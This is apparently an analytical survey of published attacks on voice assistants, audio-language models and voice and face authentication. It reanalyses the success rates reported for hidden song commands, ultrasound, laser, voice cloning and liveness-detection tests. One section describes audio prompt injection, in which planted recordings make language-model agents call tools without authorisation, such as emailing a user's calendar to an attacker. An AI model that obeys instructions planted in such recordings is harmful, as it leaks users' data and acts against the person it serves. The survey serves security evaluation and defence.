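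In October 2019, the Google, Microsoft and IBM services transcribed the songs as the chosen text for all ten commands. Amazon Transcribe did so for only four, but Amazon's Echo speaker carried out all ten. Amazon Transcribe had also failed to recognize some clean synthetic recordings of the same commands, which the Echo always recognized. Results for a company's transcription service can therefore be a poor predictor of how its assistant will respond.

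As a control, the researchers also mixed ordinary synthetic speech for eight commands into the same songs. When the speech was as faint relative to the music as the computed changes, seven of the eight commands never worked in ten plays. When the speech was loud enough to work about as often as the computed version, 43% of listeners recognised most of the command's words on first hearing. None of the 70 listeners did so with the computed songs. However, the computed songs did not pass for normal music, as 66% of the answers described noise and 16% described somebody talking.

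### One result under three definitions

Chen, Yuan and colleagues report that 98% of the commands succeeded against devices. They counted a command as successful if the device carried it out at least twice in up to 30 plays. A recording that works only one time in ten would meet this standard with probability

1 − 0.9³⁰ − 30 × 0.1 × 0.9²⁹ ≈ 82%

The 98% also includes ten phrases for IBM, which sells no voice assistant. The researchers played the songs containing those phrases aloud, recorded them, and sent the recordings to IBM's transcription service. On the four assistant products, 39 of 40 commands succeeded.

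The paper lists how often each song worked in 30 plays, so a stricter success rate can be calculated. If the one failed command counts as 30 failures, the commands worked in 629 of 1,200 plays, or 52%. The rate was 40% for Google Assistant on a phone, 49% for Microsoft's Cortana, 59% for the Echo and 62% for the Google Home speaker. Only 20 of the 40 commands worked in more than half of their plays.

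An attacker may be satisfied if a song succeeds at least once in three plays. If plays of the same song are independent, the listed counts give an average success rate of about 80% by that standard. The success rate for the same recordings is therefore 98%, 80% or 52%, depending on how success is defined.

Even the 52% comes from favourable conditions. The loudspeaker stood 5 to 50 centimetres from most devices and up to two metres from the Echo, and played at about the volume of conversation or living-room music. For most products, the researchers used only songs that had already fooled the matching transcription service with high confidence. One of the ten Google Assistant commands failed on the phone used for the other nine and worked only after the researchers changed both the phone and the loudspeaker.

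Seven of the songs worked on Apple's Siri in January 2019 but had stopped working by July. Songs mixed with plain speech had mostly stopped working too, so Chen, Yuan and colleagues suspect that Apple had made Siri ignore speech over music.

### Attacks that need less information

*Devil's Whisper* relied partly on the confidence scores that some services return with a transcript, but a company can stop returning those scores. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduced Occam, an attack that uses only the final text. The researchers tested ten commands on each of five transcription services, from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek, and all 50 attacks succeeded.

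That 100% success rate is not very informative by itself, because Occam starts from a recording that the service already transcribes as the command, then makes it sound more like an innocent one for as long as the transcript holds. This almost guarantees success, and five other methods that Zheng and colleagues tried also scored 50 out of 50. The remaining disturbance is a more useful comparison. With Occam, it averaged about 19% of the amplitude of the innocent recording, compared with 37% to 49% for the other five. Reaching that level took 30,000 queries per recording, or 10,000 on Google, which is enough traffic that a service might well notice.

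Zheng and colleagues also repeated the *Devil's Whisper* attack, within two years of the original report. On the Google and Microsoft services, where they could follow the original procedure, it succeeded for 13 of 20 commands, while Chen, Yuan and colleagues had reported 20 of 20. The companies may have changed their recognisers in the meantime, or the attack may depend on details that are hard to reproduce.

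For assistants, the same group built a version that sends no queries and instead relies on recordings computed on an open model transferring to the assistants. They played ten recordings to each of five assistants from about 15 centimetres away and counted a success if the assistant recognised the command within three plays. Siri, Cortana and iFlytek's assistant each accepted six of the ten, and Google Assistant and the Echo each accepted four, for an overall success rate of 52%. Commands laid over the original sound without this computation succeeded 20% of the time. On Siri, these plain mixtures worked for five commands and the computed recordings for six, so the computation barely improved the success rate there. It did make the commands much harder for people to recognise. On first hearing, 4% of listeners recognised the computed commands for Siri, compared with 88% for the plain mixtures.

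By 2023 such attacks needed far fewer queries and much less time. Wu and colleagues match the features of the target command on their own computer and query the service mainly to set a single constant, which balances reliability against audible noise. They report success on all five services that Zheng and colleagues had attacked, with both noise-like sounds and songs, and say that making a song took at most a sixtieth of the time earlier methods needed. *PhantomSound* (2023), by Guo and colleagues, uses only final transcripts and reduced the number of queries such an attack needs for a chosen command to about 1,500. A limit on queries therefore protects a service less than it did against Occam.

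### A command sent through a video call

An attacker who uses a loudspeaker has to get it into the victim's room. In *When Evil Calls*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022) avoided this with an attack called TAINT. They played the sound in an online meeting, and the victim's own computer speakers delivered it to a nearby assistant.

Conferencing software compresses sound, filters out some frequencies and suppresses noise, all of which can destroy a small perturbation. When Liu and colleagues played earlier attacks through Zoom, *Devil's Whisper* and most of the others failed for all ten commands. Hidden voice commands succeeded once. Occam succeeded for all ten, but its perturbation was almost twice as strong, relative to the carrier sound, as the one Zheng and colleagues had needed on Google's service without a call.

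The TAINT attack accounts for the effects of a call on the audio and uses at most 1,500 queries. Liu and colleagues tested it through Zoom, Teams, Skype, Webex and Google Meet, with ten commands for each combination of program and assistant. When placed within half a metre of the speakers, Google Assistant, Cortana and the Echo carried out the command on the first play in 115 of 150 tests, and within three plays in 142.

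| Study | How the sound arrived | Each play | Once in three plays | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Yuan and colleagues | Loudspeaker, mostly 5–50 cm away | 52% | About 80%, calculated | 98%, for two successes in 30 plays |
| Zheng and colleagues | Loudspeaker, 15 cm away | – | 52% | 52%, within three plays |
| Liu and colleagues | Video call, then speakers within 50 cm | 77%, first play | 95% | 100% over Zoom, within three plays |

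Liu and colleagues suggest that a sound designed to work over a call is also more reliable when played in a room, which may explain why their success rate on the first play is higher than the 52% for *Devil's Whisper*. The two tests used different commands and devices in different years, so the comparison is rough. TAINT was less reliable at 1.5 metres, and on a very poor connection only five of ten commands worked against Cortana, even with three plays. The attack does not work if the victim wears headphones.

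The studies also differ in what the system had to do for an attack to count as a success. A transcription service had to return text that matched the command. For voice assistants, *Devil's Whisper* required the device to respond as it would to a person, for example by switching off a light, while Zheng and colleagues required it to recognise the command correctly. An assistant can recognise a command and still decline to carry it out, so *Devil's Whisper* set a stricter standard on this point, but it was far looser in allowing 30 plays.

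### Speech that people understand and machines do not

Attackers mostly use altered speech to spoil a transcript, and it has been tested more recently than hidden commands. Liao and colleagues altered recordings so that Whisper mistranscribed them but people could still follow them. They also played 100 of these recordings through a loudspeaker and re-recorded them with smartphones. The word error rate was 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for unaltered speech played the same way. Playback did not noticeably weaken the attack, because the attack changes broad qualities of the voice that a microphone has to preserve. The trial tested an open model, not a commercial assistant, in one indoor setting at a fixed volume.

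*Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) comes closer to a retest of current products. It presents a method for people who want to keep commercial services from transcribing their speech, and tests it on Google Assistant, Alexa and Siri with a laptop's speakers and two phones. With ten recordings, the altered speech defeated Siri 93% of the time on average and Google Assistant 73%. At ten centimetres, all ten recordings worked against Google Assistant. Alexa was the hardest to defeat. Assistants of the mid-2020s therefore still misheard deliberately altered speech, but preventing an assistant from understanding speech is much easier than making it carry out a command, so these rates cannot be compared with those for hidden commands.

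In *SMACK* (2023), Yu, Chang and colleagues showed that an attacker can also make a system produce a chosen transcript by changing the intonation and rhythm of a sentence instead of adding noise. The altered sentence still sounded like a person talking.

Attacks that need little computation do much less damage than elaborate ones. In *Decoding Deception* (2025), Aravindhan G, Govindarajulu and Shah, of a Bosch security group, test perturbations that take under a minute to compute on open models. At 35 decibels below the speech, or less than a fiftieth of its amplitude, the perturbations raised the error rate of a small version of Whisper only from 5.60% to 5.66%, although the paper's summary describes them as "subtle yet impactful" at that level. The error rate reached 26.74% at 19 decibels below the speech and 64.80% at 15, where the perturbation had nearly a fifth of the speech's amplitude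 and would be plainly audible.

A version of Whisper distilled from the large model was more robust, with an error rate of 6.37% at 19 decibels. Without access to the model, the Bosch group needed noise at 63% to 84% of the amplitude of the speech to reach a 50% error rate. Ordinary noise that loud would also spoil many transcripts. Their results show that quick, simple perturbations pose little threat to good recognisers, but do not cover slower attacks such as Liao and colleagues'.

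### Ultrasound and laser light

Attacks on the microphone need no adversarial example. The attacker takes a normal recording of a voice command and moves it to a form that people cannot hear. Let m(t) be the voice waveform and f a frequency above the range of human hearing. The attacker plays

s(t) = (1 + m(t)) × cos(2πft)

This is an ultrasonic tone whose strength follows the voice, in the way that AM radio carries speech. An ideal microphone would record only the ultrasound, and the device would filter it out. Real microphones are slightly non-linear, so their output is closer to

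a × s(t) + b × s(t)²

Since cos² = ½ + ½ cos(4πft), the squared term contains

(b/2) × (1 + m(t))² = b/2 + b × m(t) + (b/2) × m(t)²

The middle term, b × m(t), is the original voice command, now at ordinary speech frequencies. The constant makes no sound, and the last term is mild distortion. The device removes the remaining ultrasound and passes the command to the recogniser.

The network then receives a recording of somebody saying "open the door" and transcribes it correctly. Training it on adversarial examples would not help, and a more accurate recogniser would follow the command more reliably. The attacker also needs no queries and no knowledge of the model. Because the fault lies in the microphone and its circuits, the remedy has to start there, with better filtering or a check for traces that the conversion leaves in the signal.

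In *DolphinAttack* (2017), Zhang, Yan and colleagues got Siri, Google Now, the Echo and other systems to accept inaudible commands from less than two metres away. Greater range is difficult because the attacker's loudspeaker, like the target's microphone, is non-linear. Playing the command louder makes some of it audible, which gives the attack away.

*A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) describes a device built to reduce this leakage. It was tested on twelve phones and smart devices with assistants from Apple, Amazon, Google, Xiaomi and Huawei. In four scenarios, at least half of the attempts succeeded from more than four metres away. *SUAD* (2025) sends the ultrasound through a solid object, such as a table top, instead of the air. On six smartphones it activated the assistant more than 89.8% of the time. This figure measures only activation,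 the first step of an attack, and not completed commands.

Attackers can also send commands to voice assistants with light instead of ultrasound. In *Light Commands* (2020), Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues pointed a laser at the microphones of phones and smart speakers and varied its brightness to match the waveform of a spoken command. The microphones converted the light into an electrical signal, as they would sound. The attack worked at up to 110 metres and through a closed window, but it requires precise aim and a clear line of sight to the microphone opening.

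The songs that fooled Siri stopped working within six months, probably after an ordinary software update. Ultrasound attacks still worked on phones and smart devices eight years after *DolphinAttack*. A company can quickly update its recogniser but can't change the microphones in devices it has already sold.

### Assistants built on language models

Many newer assistants pass sound directly to a language model, which can answer questions about a recording and use tools, such as web search or email. The model may treat words in a recording as instructions from its user. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, tested whether an outsider can exploit this with an altered recording without knowing the user's request.

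Researchers used recordings to attack 13 open models to which they had full access, most with seven to nine billion parameters. The aims included making the model refuse requests, spread a false statement or pass on a malicious link. They tested each recording with 100 user requests that they had not used to make it. The average success rate across the models ranged from 84% to 94%, depending on the aim. The attacks succeeded much less often on one older model, SpeechGPT, with rates of 15% to 42%.

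For the three models that could use tools, an attack counted as a success only if the model called the right tool, in the right format, with the right details. This is a much better measure of harm than a matching transcript. In one test, the recording contained an instruction to read the user's calendar and email the contents to the attacker. Mistral's Voxtral Mini included the planted instruction in its output 89% of the time but completed the task only 59% of the time, often because it first asked the user to confirm the email.

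The team then sent recordings to three commercial voice agents, one from Microsoft and two from Mistral. The agents carried out an unauthorised tool action in 58%, 65% and 41% of attempts. These rates somewhat overstate how often a new recording would succeed, because the researchers sent only recordings that had already worked on a local model. About 85% of tool attacks had succeeded on the local versions of the first two agents, so the rates for new recordings would be roughly 50% and 55%.

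Two of the three agents are hosted versions of models that the companies also publish, so the attackers could compute the recordings on practically the same network. The third, Voxtral Small, shares its audio encoder with the published Voxtral Mini but has a different language model, and it was the hardest to attack. Chen, Wang and colleagues say that attacks still do not transfer well enough between model families. They did not attack phones, smart speakers or the leading closed models. They judged how noticeable the changes were by computed measures of sound quality, without listeners, so the description "imperceptible" in the title was not tested on people.

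Audio often passes through compression before it reaches an assistant, for example in a phone call or a messaging app. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can design recordings that still work after compression. Compression had seemed a useful obstacle because it removes detail that people barely hear, and many perturbations consist of such detail. On three open models, the attack recordings produced the planted text 85.5% of the time on average after moderate-quality compression with Opus, a format common in internet calls. In a direct comparison on one of the models, a conventional perturbation of the same strength, also prepared for compression, never succeeded more than 26% of the time.

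The result depends on the audio format. Recordings prepared for Opus also worked after MP3 compression in most cases, but after AAC compression, success on spoken banking requests fell to 2% or less on two of the three models. The changes to the recordings were also sizable. In the direct comparison, the disturbance had about half the amplitude of the original recording, though the words remained easy to understand by a computed measure.

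Roh and colleagues count an attack as successful when the planted text appears word for word in the model's output. In their banking scenario, the model might write that it has confirmed a transfer, but no bank account was connected, so no money could move. The attack also required full access to each model, and recordings made for one model did not work on the other two. The study is strong evidence that compression alone gives no protection, but much weaker evidence about what would happen on a call to a real bank.

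### From a false command to harm

A wake word keeps an assistant from reacting to ordinary conversation, but an attacker can include it in the recording. The songs in *Devil's Whisper* contained both the wake word and the command. Some commands were harmless, such as asking about the weather. Others could harm the victim, such as "open my door", "call 911", or "turn on airplane mode", which cuts off a phone's connections.

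A voice assistant usually responds with a light or a spoken answer, so a person in the room may notice an attack even when the command was inaudible. Repeating the command makes this more likely. An attacker who needs to play a noisy song several times at conversational volume depends on the room being empty or the victim ignoring the repeated song.

Requiring users to confirm a command makes the attack harder because a second recording has to work at the right moment. If each recording works 52% of the time, as in *Devil's Whisper*, and the two are independent, both work in about 27% of attempts. A spoken PIN helps more, since even a recording the assistant understands fails without the right number. Manufacturers cannot require confirmation or a PIN for every request without making the assistant tiresome to use, so the protection depends on which actions they consider risky.

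A low success rate can be enough for an attacker who does not care whose device responds, as with attacks on many accounts at once. Chen, Yuan and colleagues give the example of a song on the radio that changes the destination in drivers' navigation apps. Their tests used a loudspeaker close to a single device, and the success rate for a real broadcast could be far lower.

An instruction planted in a recording that the user supplies avoids several of these barriers. A user who asks an assistant to summarise a meeting or identify a piece of music has already activated it, and processing the file is part of the request. A check of the speaker's voice would pass because the rightful user made the request, even though the planted instruction comes from the recording. The main safeguards are then limits on what the assistant may do without asking, such as the confirmation that stopped some of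 the emails on Voxtral Mini.

When a command arrives through the microphone, a check on the speaker's identity can reject a song or synthetic voice that the recogniser would otherwise accept as a command. The check offers less protection against ultrasound, because an attacker who has a recording of the owner can transmit the owner's voice. The protection it adds therefore depends on how well it withstands recorded, cloned and altered voices.

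## Tests of voice authentication

An attacker can often find a bank customer's voice in online videos or record it during a phone call, then use cloning software to generate any speech in that voice. The matcher compares the caller's voice with the enrolled one, so it gives a good clone a high score, just as a face matcher accepts a good photograph. Voice authentication therefore needs a second check, and its security depends mainly on how well that check works.

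### The checks a caller has to pass

The second check is a detector, which estimates whether the sound comes from a live speaker or from a recording or speech program, much as a liveness check does for faces. Some detectors look for signs of a moving mouth, but such detectors are sensitive to the microphone and its position. Vendors such as Nuance and ID R&D analyse only the sound, which is more practical for telephone banking.

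Stricter services also ask the caller to repeat a random phrase and use speech recognition to check the words. This stops an attacker who has only old recordings, but a clone can say whatever the bank asks. In 2023, Kassis and Hengartner, in *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, wrote the full condition for a recording x, a claimed identity u and a requested phrase t roughly as

access = match(x, u) AND genuine(x) AND phrase(x, t)

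A single recording has to pass all the checks, so the attacker's chance of success is at most the chance of passing the hardest one. It can be lower, because a change that gets the recording past the detector may make the voice less like the victim's or garble the words.

The matcher and the detector also each reject some genuine callers. If each independently rejects 3% of them, together they reject 1 − 0.97², or 5.9%. A bank can let those callers answer personal questions instead, but an attacker who knows the answers can then get through too.

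### An attack on the detector

Kassis and Hengartner suspected that detectors rely on incidental flaws in synthetic speech. The pauses between words are too quiet, there is no breath or room echo, and the speech program leaves a faint noise. They altered cloned speech to remove or cover these flaws, and strengthened the frequencies where they expected detectors to be less accurate. Finally, they used their own voice matcher to bring the speech closer to the victim's voice. The method needs no access to the target system and takes about four seconds per attempt.

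The researchers tested their changes on 474 synthetic recordings of 48 speakers, which they had picked by ear for quality from a 2019 research collection. Each of 14 open detectors accepted between 1.9% and 4.0% of the unaltered recordings. After the changes, the detectors accepted between 11.6% and 65.8%. The most resistant detector, WAV2VEC, was also the newest, and its developers had trained it on speech with added noise.

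The clones did not have to be altered to fool the matchers. Amazon Connect Voice ID, a commercial service that call centres use to recognise callers, accepted 69% of the unaltered clones and 65% of the altered ones. It had no detector for fake voices at the time, but Amazon added one after Kassis and Hengartner reported their findings.

### How one attack gave both 99% and 10%

*How secure are voice authentication systems really?*, a University of Waterloo press release about the study, gives a success rate of up to 99% within six attempts. Kassis and Hengartner calculated this rate rather than making six attempts on a complete system. They took the share of recordings that passed both a given matcher and a given detector, multiplied it by 86% to allow for the phrase check, and applied the formula for repeated independent attempts. The 86% comes from only 25 recordings, which they sent to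 two commercial speech recognition services.

The table shows some of their results for altered recordings. The single-attempt rates are worked back from the published figures for three attempts.

| Matcher | Detector | One attempt | Six attempts | Six attempts with unaltered clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research model | MCG | 57% | 99.3% | 10.8% |
| Amazon Voice ID | MCG | 34% | 92.0% | 3.8% |
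| Amazon Voice ID | AASIST-L | 10% | 46.2% | 2.6% |
| Amazon Voice ID | WAV2VEC | 3% | 16.5% | 8.7% |
| Amazon Voice ID | LCNN | 2% | 9.6% | 3.8% |

The 99% success rate is for six attempts against the weakest detector, combined with a research matcher that accepted every altered recording. The calculation also treats the attempts as independent, although the alterations hardly vary between attempts. If some victims' clones always passed and the others always failed, the rate after six attempts would still be 57%, the same as after one. An attacker could vary the attempts more by switching cloning programs, so the true rate is probably between 57% and 99%.

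For Amazon's service, the press release gives much lower success rates: 10% for one four-second attack and over 40% in less than thirty seconds. These figures closely match the results calculated for Voice ID with AASIST-L, an academic detector, since six four-second attempts take 24 seconds. If they come from that calculation, they do not describe Voice ID as Amazon sold it, which had no detector and accepted most clones at the first attempt. The paper left testing Amazon's own detector to future work, so the figures could also come from a later test of it.

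The gap between 99% and 10% is not evidence that commercial matchers resist cloning. Much of the gap arises because the 99% figure allows six attempts and the 10% figure only one. Most of the rest comes from the detector, since Voice ID combined with the weakest detector would have let the attacker in 92% of the time within six attempts.

Kassis and Hengartner also sent the recordings through real telephone calls to the eight detectors that could handle telephone sound. WAV2VEC accepted 6.0% of the altered clones, and the others accepted 22% to 57%. The attack was less successful by phone against only three of the eight, although the paper describes it as less successful by phone in general. The seven older detectors also accepted more of the unaltered clones by phone (8% to 14%) than as files (2% to 3%), even after the researchers had adjusted the thresholds for telephone sound.

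*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) objects that the attacker needs a phone modified to feed sound directly into a banking app, which many apps block. This obstacle does not apply to telephone banking, where the attacker can call from a computer.

### A competition for detectors

ASVspoof is a series of public competitions for detectors of fake speech. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the fifth edition, which used nearly 2,000 people who had recorded audiobooks on their own equipment, whereas earlier editions mostly used about 100 speakers in a studio. The main test contained 138,688 genuine recordings and 542,086 fakes, many of them compressed as they would be in a phone call or an online video.

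The fakes came from 16 attacks that did not appear in the training data. The contributors who made them had tuned their programs against a matcher and several detectors supplied by the organisers. Seven of the attacks also passed the fake voice through a computed filter. One such filter, Malafide, makes fake speech harder to detect, and another, Malacopula, makes matchers more likely to accept it. One of the seven attacks used both filters.

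The organisers reported each detector's equal error rate, which is its error rate when set to accept fakes as often as it rejects genuine recordings. Among teams that used only the competition's training data, the best rate was 8.61% and the median was about 24%. Among teams that could add outside data and large pre-trained speech models, the best was 2.59% and the median was about 6.7%. The second group's results are the better guide to commercial products, since vendors face no limit on training data.

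Low error rates on older data did not carry over to the new test. AASIST, one of the detectors that Kassis and Hengartner had attacked, had an equal error rate of 0.83% on the 2019 competition's data. After the organisers retrained it for the 2024 competition, its error rate was 29.12%.

In a second part of the competition, systems had to reject both strangers and fakes. Among the teams that submitted separate scores for the two checks, the best system rejected 4.32% of genuine users and accepted the same share of strangers and of fakes, at thresholds that made the three error rates equal. The organisers' matcher had an equal error rate of about 5% on strangers alone, so a good detector of fakes can add protection without making the system much less accurate.

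### The threshold a bank would need

An equal error rate assumes an ideal threshold, chosen with knowledge of which recordings are fake. A bank has to set its threshold in advance. The organisers therefore ranked detectors by a cost:

cost = β × genuine rejection rate + attack acceptance rate

They assumed that 5% of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake is ten times as costly as rejecting a genuine one. This gives

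β = (1 × 0.95) / (10 × 0.05) = 1.9

At the threshold that follows from these assumptions, the winning detector accepted every recording, fake or genuine, because its scores ran from 0 to 1 and the threshold was meant for a different scale. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), a later evaluation with the same short title, shows that a simple conversion of the scores largely fixes the problem. The case is still a warning to buyers, because a detector that separates fake from real speech very well can fail completely if it is set up wrongly.

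A real bank would also need a different threshold. Suppose one call in 10,000 is fake. If accepting a fake still costs ten times as much as rejecting a customer, β rises to about 1,000, so the bank must reject almost no genuine callers. A detector with a 3% error rate would flag about 300 genuine callers for every fake call. The bank can loosen the threshold, which lets more fakes through, or decide that accepting a fake costs far more than ten times as much as rejecting a customer. Equal error rates are therefore a poor guide to how many clones would pass at the threshold a bank uses.

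### Unfamiliar voices and current clones

After the competition, the organisers asked leading teams to run their detectors on other collections. Four of the top five teams in the group with outside data agreed. The table shows the range of their equal error rates on 3,000 genuine and 3,000 fake recordings from each collection.

| Collection | Equal error rate of the four detectors |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3–4.3% |
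| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4–12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3–26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone | 13.1–25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfakes | 10.6–14.9% |
| Celebrities and politicians online | 6.9–14.7% |

Many of the unfamiliar fakes were older and cruder than those in the competition, so the detectors had evidently learned features specific to one collection. Mixing the training data helped only a little. When Wang and colleagues trained another detector on different combinations of the ASVspoof collections, the best average error rate over 14 test sets was 11%.

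Detectors have since improved greatly on the competition's own data. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a November paper from the vendor Neural Defend, reports an equal error rate of 0.14%, about one-eighteenth of the 2024 winner's. The detector recognised at least 99.9% of the fakes from 15 of the 16 attacks, including those made with the Malafide and Malacopula filters. Its remaining weaknesses were YourTTS, a publicly available voice-cloning program, and recordings that had been through two kinds of compression.

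Telephone compression seems to matter less than the cloning program. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) describes an academic system with an error rate of 3.60% on the same test. The rate stayed between 2.88% and 3.49% for ten kinds of compression and rose to 4.48% for the most heavily compressed speech. Across the attacks, it ranged from 0.48% to 7.74% and was again highest for YourTTS. An earlier entrant had more trouble with phone-quality sound. Its hardest condition was a narrow-band speech format at low data rates, according to *XMUspeech Systems for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2025).

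These tests use fakes made by 2024, which developers have been able to study since. They show that a detector can learn to recognise known cloning programs, even after compression, but not how well it will do against next year's programs. Another Neural Defend paper, *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), cites earlier research in which open detectors' scores on a standard measure fell by about half when tested on fake audio that had circulated in 2024. The measure rates how well a detector separates real from fake, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork, so a good detector that loses half its score is close to useless. The same paper ranks two of the company's detectors first among 28 on a leaderboard for commercial products.

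A bank cannot rely on staff to catch what a detector misses. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), listeners recognised 71% of fake recordings overall, but only 61% to 66% of those made by commercial cloning services and by speech generators built like language models. They also mistook more than a third of the genuine recordings for fakes.

### Whether attackers still need computed changes

Ordinary voice cloning is enough to fool a matcher that has no detector for fake speech. Amazon's service accepted slightly more of the unaltered clones than of the altered ones, so altering them would have added work without helping an attacker. A clone can also answer a random prompt, whereas many attacks that optimise a recording against a matcher take too long or need hundreds of queries.

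Computed changes still help an attacker when the system has a detector. They multiplied the acceptance rate by 3.8 on the least affected detector in Kassis and Hengartner's study and by more than five on most of the others. *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026) found that adversarially filtered voices were still among the hardest for its combined system to distinguish from genuine speech. Researchers are also still developing such attacks. *Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)* (2025) starts with a clone made from as little as ten seconds of the victim's speech and repeatedly adjusts it based on the system's responses, which may be only "accepted" or "rejected". A limit on failed attempts would make this attack much harder.

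However, an attacker can also get past a detector by choosing a cloning program it handles badly. For the better entries in ASVspoof 5 that could use outside data, the hardest attack to detect was unfiltered YourTTS, ahead of all seven attacks with computed filters. This approach takes no expertise in optimisation, though the attacker may not know which program will work. Many attacks therefore no longer need computed changes. Such changes matter most against a good, up-to-date detector, but the published tests provide the least evidence about that case, because the filters in ASVspoof 5 were not designed to fool the detectors of 2026.

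### A reporter's call to Lloyds

In February 2023 Joseph Cox, a reporter at Vice, used a clone of his own voice to get into his account at Lloyds Bank in the UK. According to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*, he uploaded five minutes of his speech to a free service from ElevenLabs. The clone worked after adjustments, such as having it read a longer text to sound more natural. Cox could then see his balance and recent transactions. IAPP's *Reporter hacks into own bank account using AI generated voice recording* (2023) quotes the security executive Rachel Tobac, who advised organisations to replace voice authentication with multi-factor authentication as soon as possible.

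The call showed that a cheap, publicly available clone could pass a working bank's complete system, including any detector it had, which no laboratory test of separate components can show. But one success in one trial gives almost no information about the success rate, since it is compatible at the 95% level with any true rate from 2.5% to 100%. Even that calculation is generous, because Cox made adjustments. Reporters are also less likely to publish a story about a clone that failed.

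A consenting account holder can record clean speech for the clone, knows the answers to other security questions, and can keep trying without fear of arrest, all advantages that a thief may lack. Cox's test also stopped at viewing the account, so it did not show whether the clone could have moved money. The test is good evidence that Lloyds' voice check was unsafe as the sole barrier to account information in early 2023, but weak evidence about other banks or about Lloyds today.

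### What banks have done

Voice authentication remains in use despite these demonstrations. *The Wake-up Call* (Transaction Intelligence, 2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint as authentication, and that "AI has fully defeated that". In March 2026, *When Voice Is No Longer Proof* (Shearman, 2026) described voice authentication as still widely deployed in finance and public services. Altman's claim is accurate for a matcher used alone, but too strong for a matcher combined with a good detector, which stops most known clones.

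Soha's *Tin vui cho hàng triệu người dùng của một ngân hàng*, a Vietnamese news report from July 2026, describes the introduction of voice authentication in the call centre of VietinBank, a large bank. The system identifies customers in the first seconds of a call and keeps checking the voice until the end. It replaces questions about names, birth dates and identity numbers, which criminals can answer with stolen data. VietinBank says that nobody can copy a voice's characteristics exactly, but an attacker doesn't need an exact copy, because a clone only has to score above the system's threshold.

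In May 2026, Russia's T-Bank responded to criminals who were frightening people with stories about stolen voices. Mail.ru's *Мошенники запугивают кражей биометрии и предлагают перевод на свой счёт* quotes Mikhail Bulatov, who heads an identification centre at the bank. He said that a voice recording would not open someone's bank account, because banks use several layers of protection, and that the state services portal does not offer voice login. Neither T-Bank nor VietinBank gave an attack acceptance rate, so customers cannot tell how much of the protection comes from the voice check.

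Bankers elsewhere say that voice cloning is a threat and that they are working on stepped-up verification, according to American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*. Going back to security questions would not solve the problem. A Michigan credit union concluded that such questions had become obsolete too, according to a case study by the voice-security vendor Pindrop that Biometric Update summarises in *Deepfake voice fraud dupes Swiss businessman into transferring millions*. A bank can instead use the voice to speed up routine enquiries and require a separate factor, such as approval in its app, before a caller can move money. A clone that passes the voice check would then expose the victim's account details but could not empty the account.

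## Independent tests of face recognition products

Buyers can often find an attack acceptance rate for a face recognition product, because government laboratories, certification bodies and consumer groups test these systems with photographs, screens and masks and count how many the systems accept. Most of these tests concern the liveness check, not the matcher. VietinBank and T-Bank, by contrast, publish no attack acceptance rate for their voice checks.

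### How a product test works

In a product test, the laboratory chooses its attacks beforehand and tries the same ones on every product, whereas a researcher attacking a model usually keeps adjusting the input until the attack works. Using the same attacks makes the results comparable between products, which is rare for research attacks. But the results cover only the props the laboratory used, and the testers do not adapt their attacks when a product resists.

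The laboratory also needs genuine users, because a product could stop every attack by rejecting everybody. Suppose a liveness check gives each image a score, with higher scores for images that look more like an attack, and rejects those that reach a threshold T. The two error rates are then

attack acceptance rate(T) = attack images that score below T / all attack images

genuine rejection rate(T) = genuine images that score T or more / all genuine images

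Lowering T catches more attacks but turns away more genuine users, so neither rate means much without the other.

*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of test. A technology test runs the software on stored images, without the user or the camera. In a scenario test, volunteers go through the check in a setting that imitates real use. An operational test measures a system where it is deployed. The last two are more realistic, but they cost more and are harder to repeat.

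### NIST's test of 82 algorithms

NIST tested liveness checks in early 2023. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports the results for 82 prototype algorithms from 45 developers. The test used about 21,000 genuine images and 20,000 attack images covering nine types of attack. All 82 algorithms checked for impersonation, and 27 also checked for evasion.

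NIST reported each algorithm's results at two thresholds. One rejects 1% of genuine images, which suits a busy border gate where staff cannot check many travellers by hand. The other accepts 1% of attacks, which suits a bank that would rather inconvenience customers than let in a thief. The table shows the results for impersonation from single photographs. NIST named only the attacks that several developers detected well, to discourage developers from tuning their software to the remaining attacks.

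| Attack | Images | Attacks accepted at 1% genuine rejection: best algorithm | Same, tenth-best algorithm | Genuine images rejected at 1% attack acceptance: best algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photo or screen | 1,417 | 0% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| The same, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5% | 6% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 6% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 7% | 47% | 6.9% |
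| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13% | 59% | 20.0% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% | 42% | 1.2% |

Four algorithms detected every attack that used a photo or screen when the edges of the paper or tablet and the subject's hands were visible. Zooming in to hide them raised the error rates of all the algorithms. One of the four, from Alice Biometrics, then missed at least about 6% of attacks. The algorithms had therefore been relying partly on the edge of the tablet, which an attacker can keep out of the picture.

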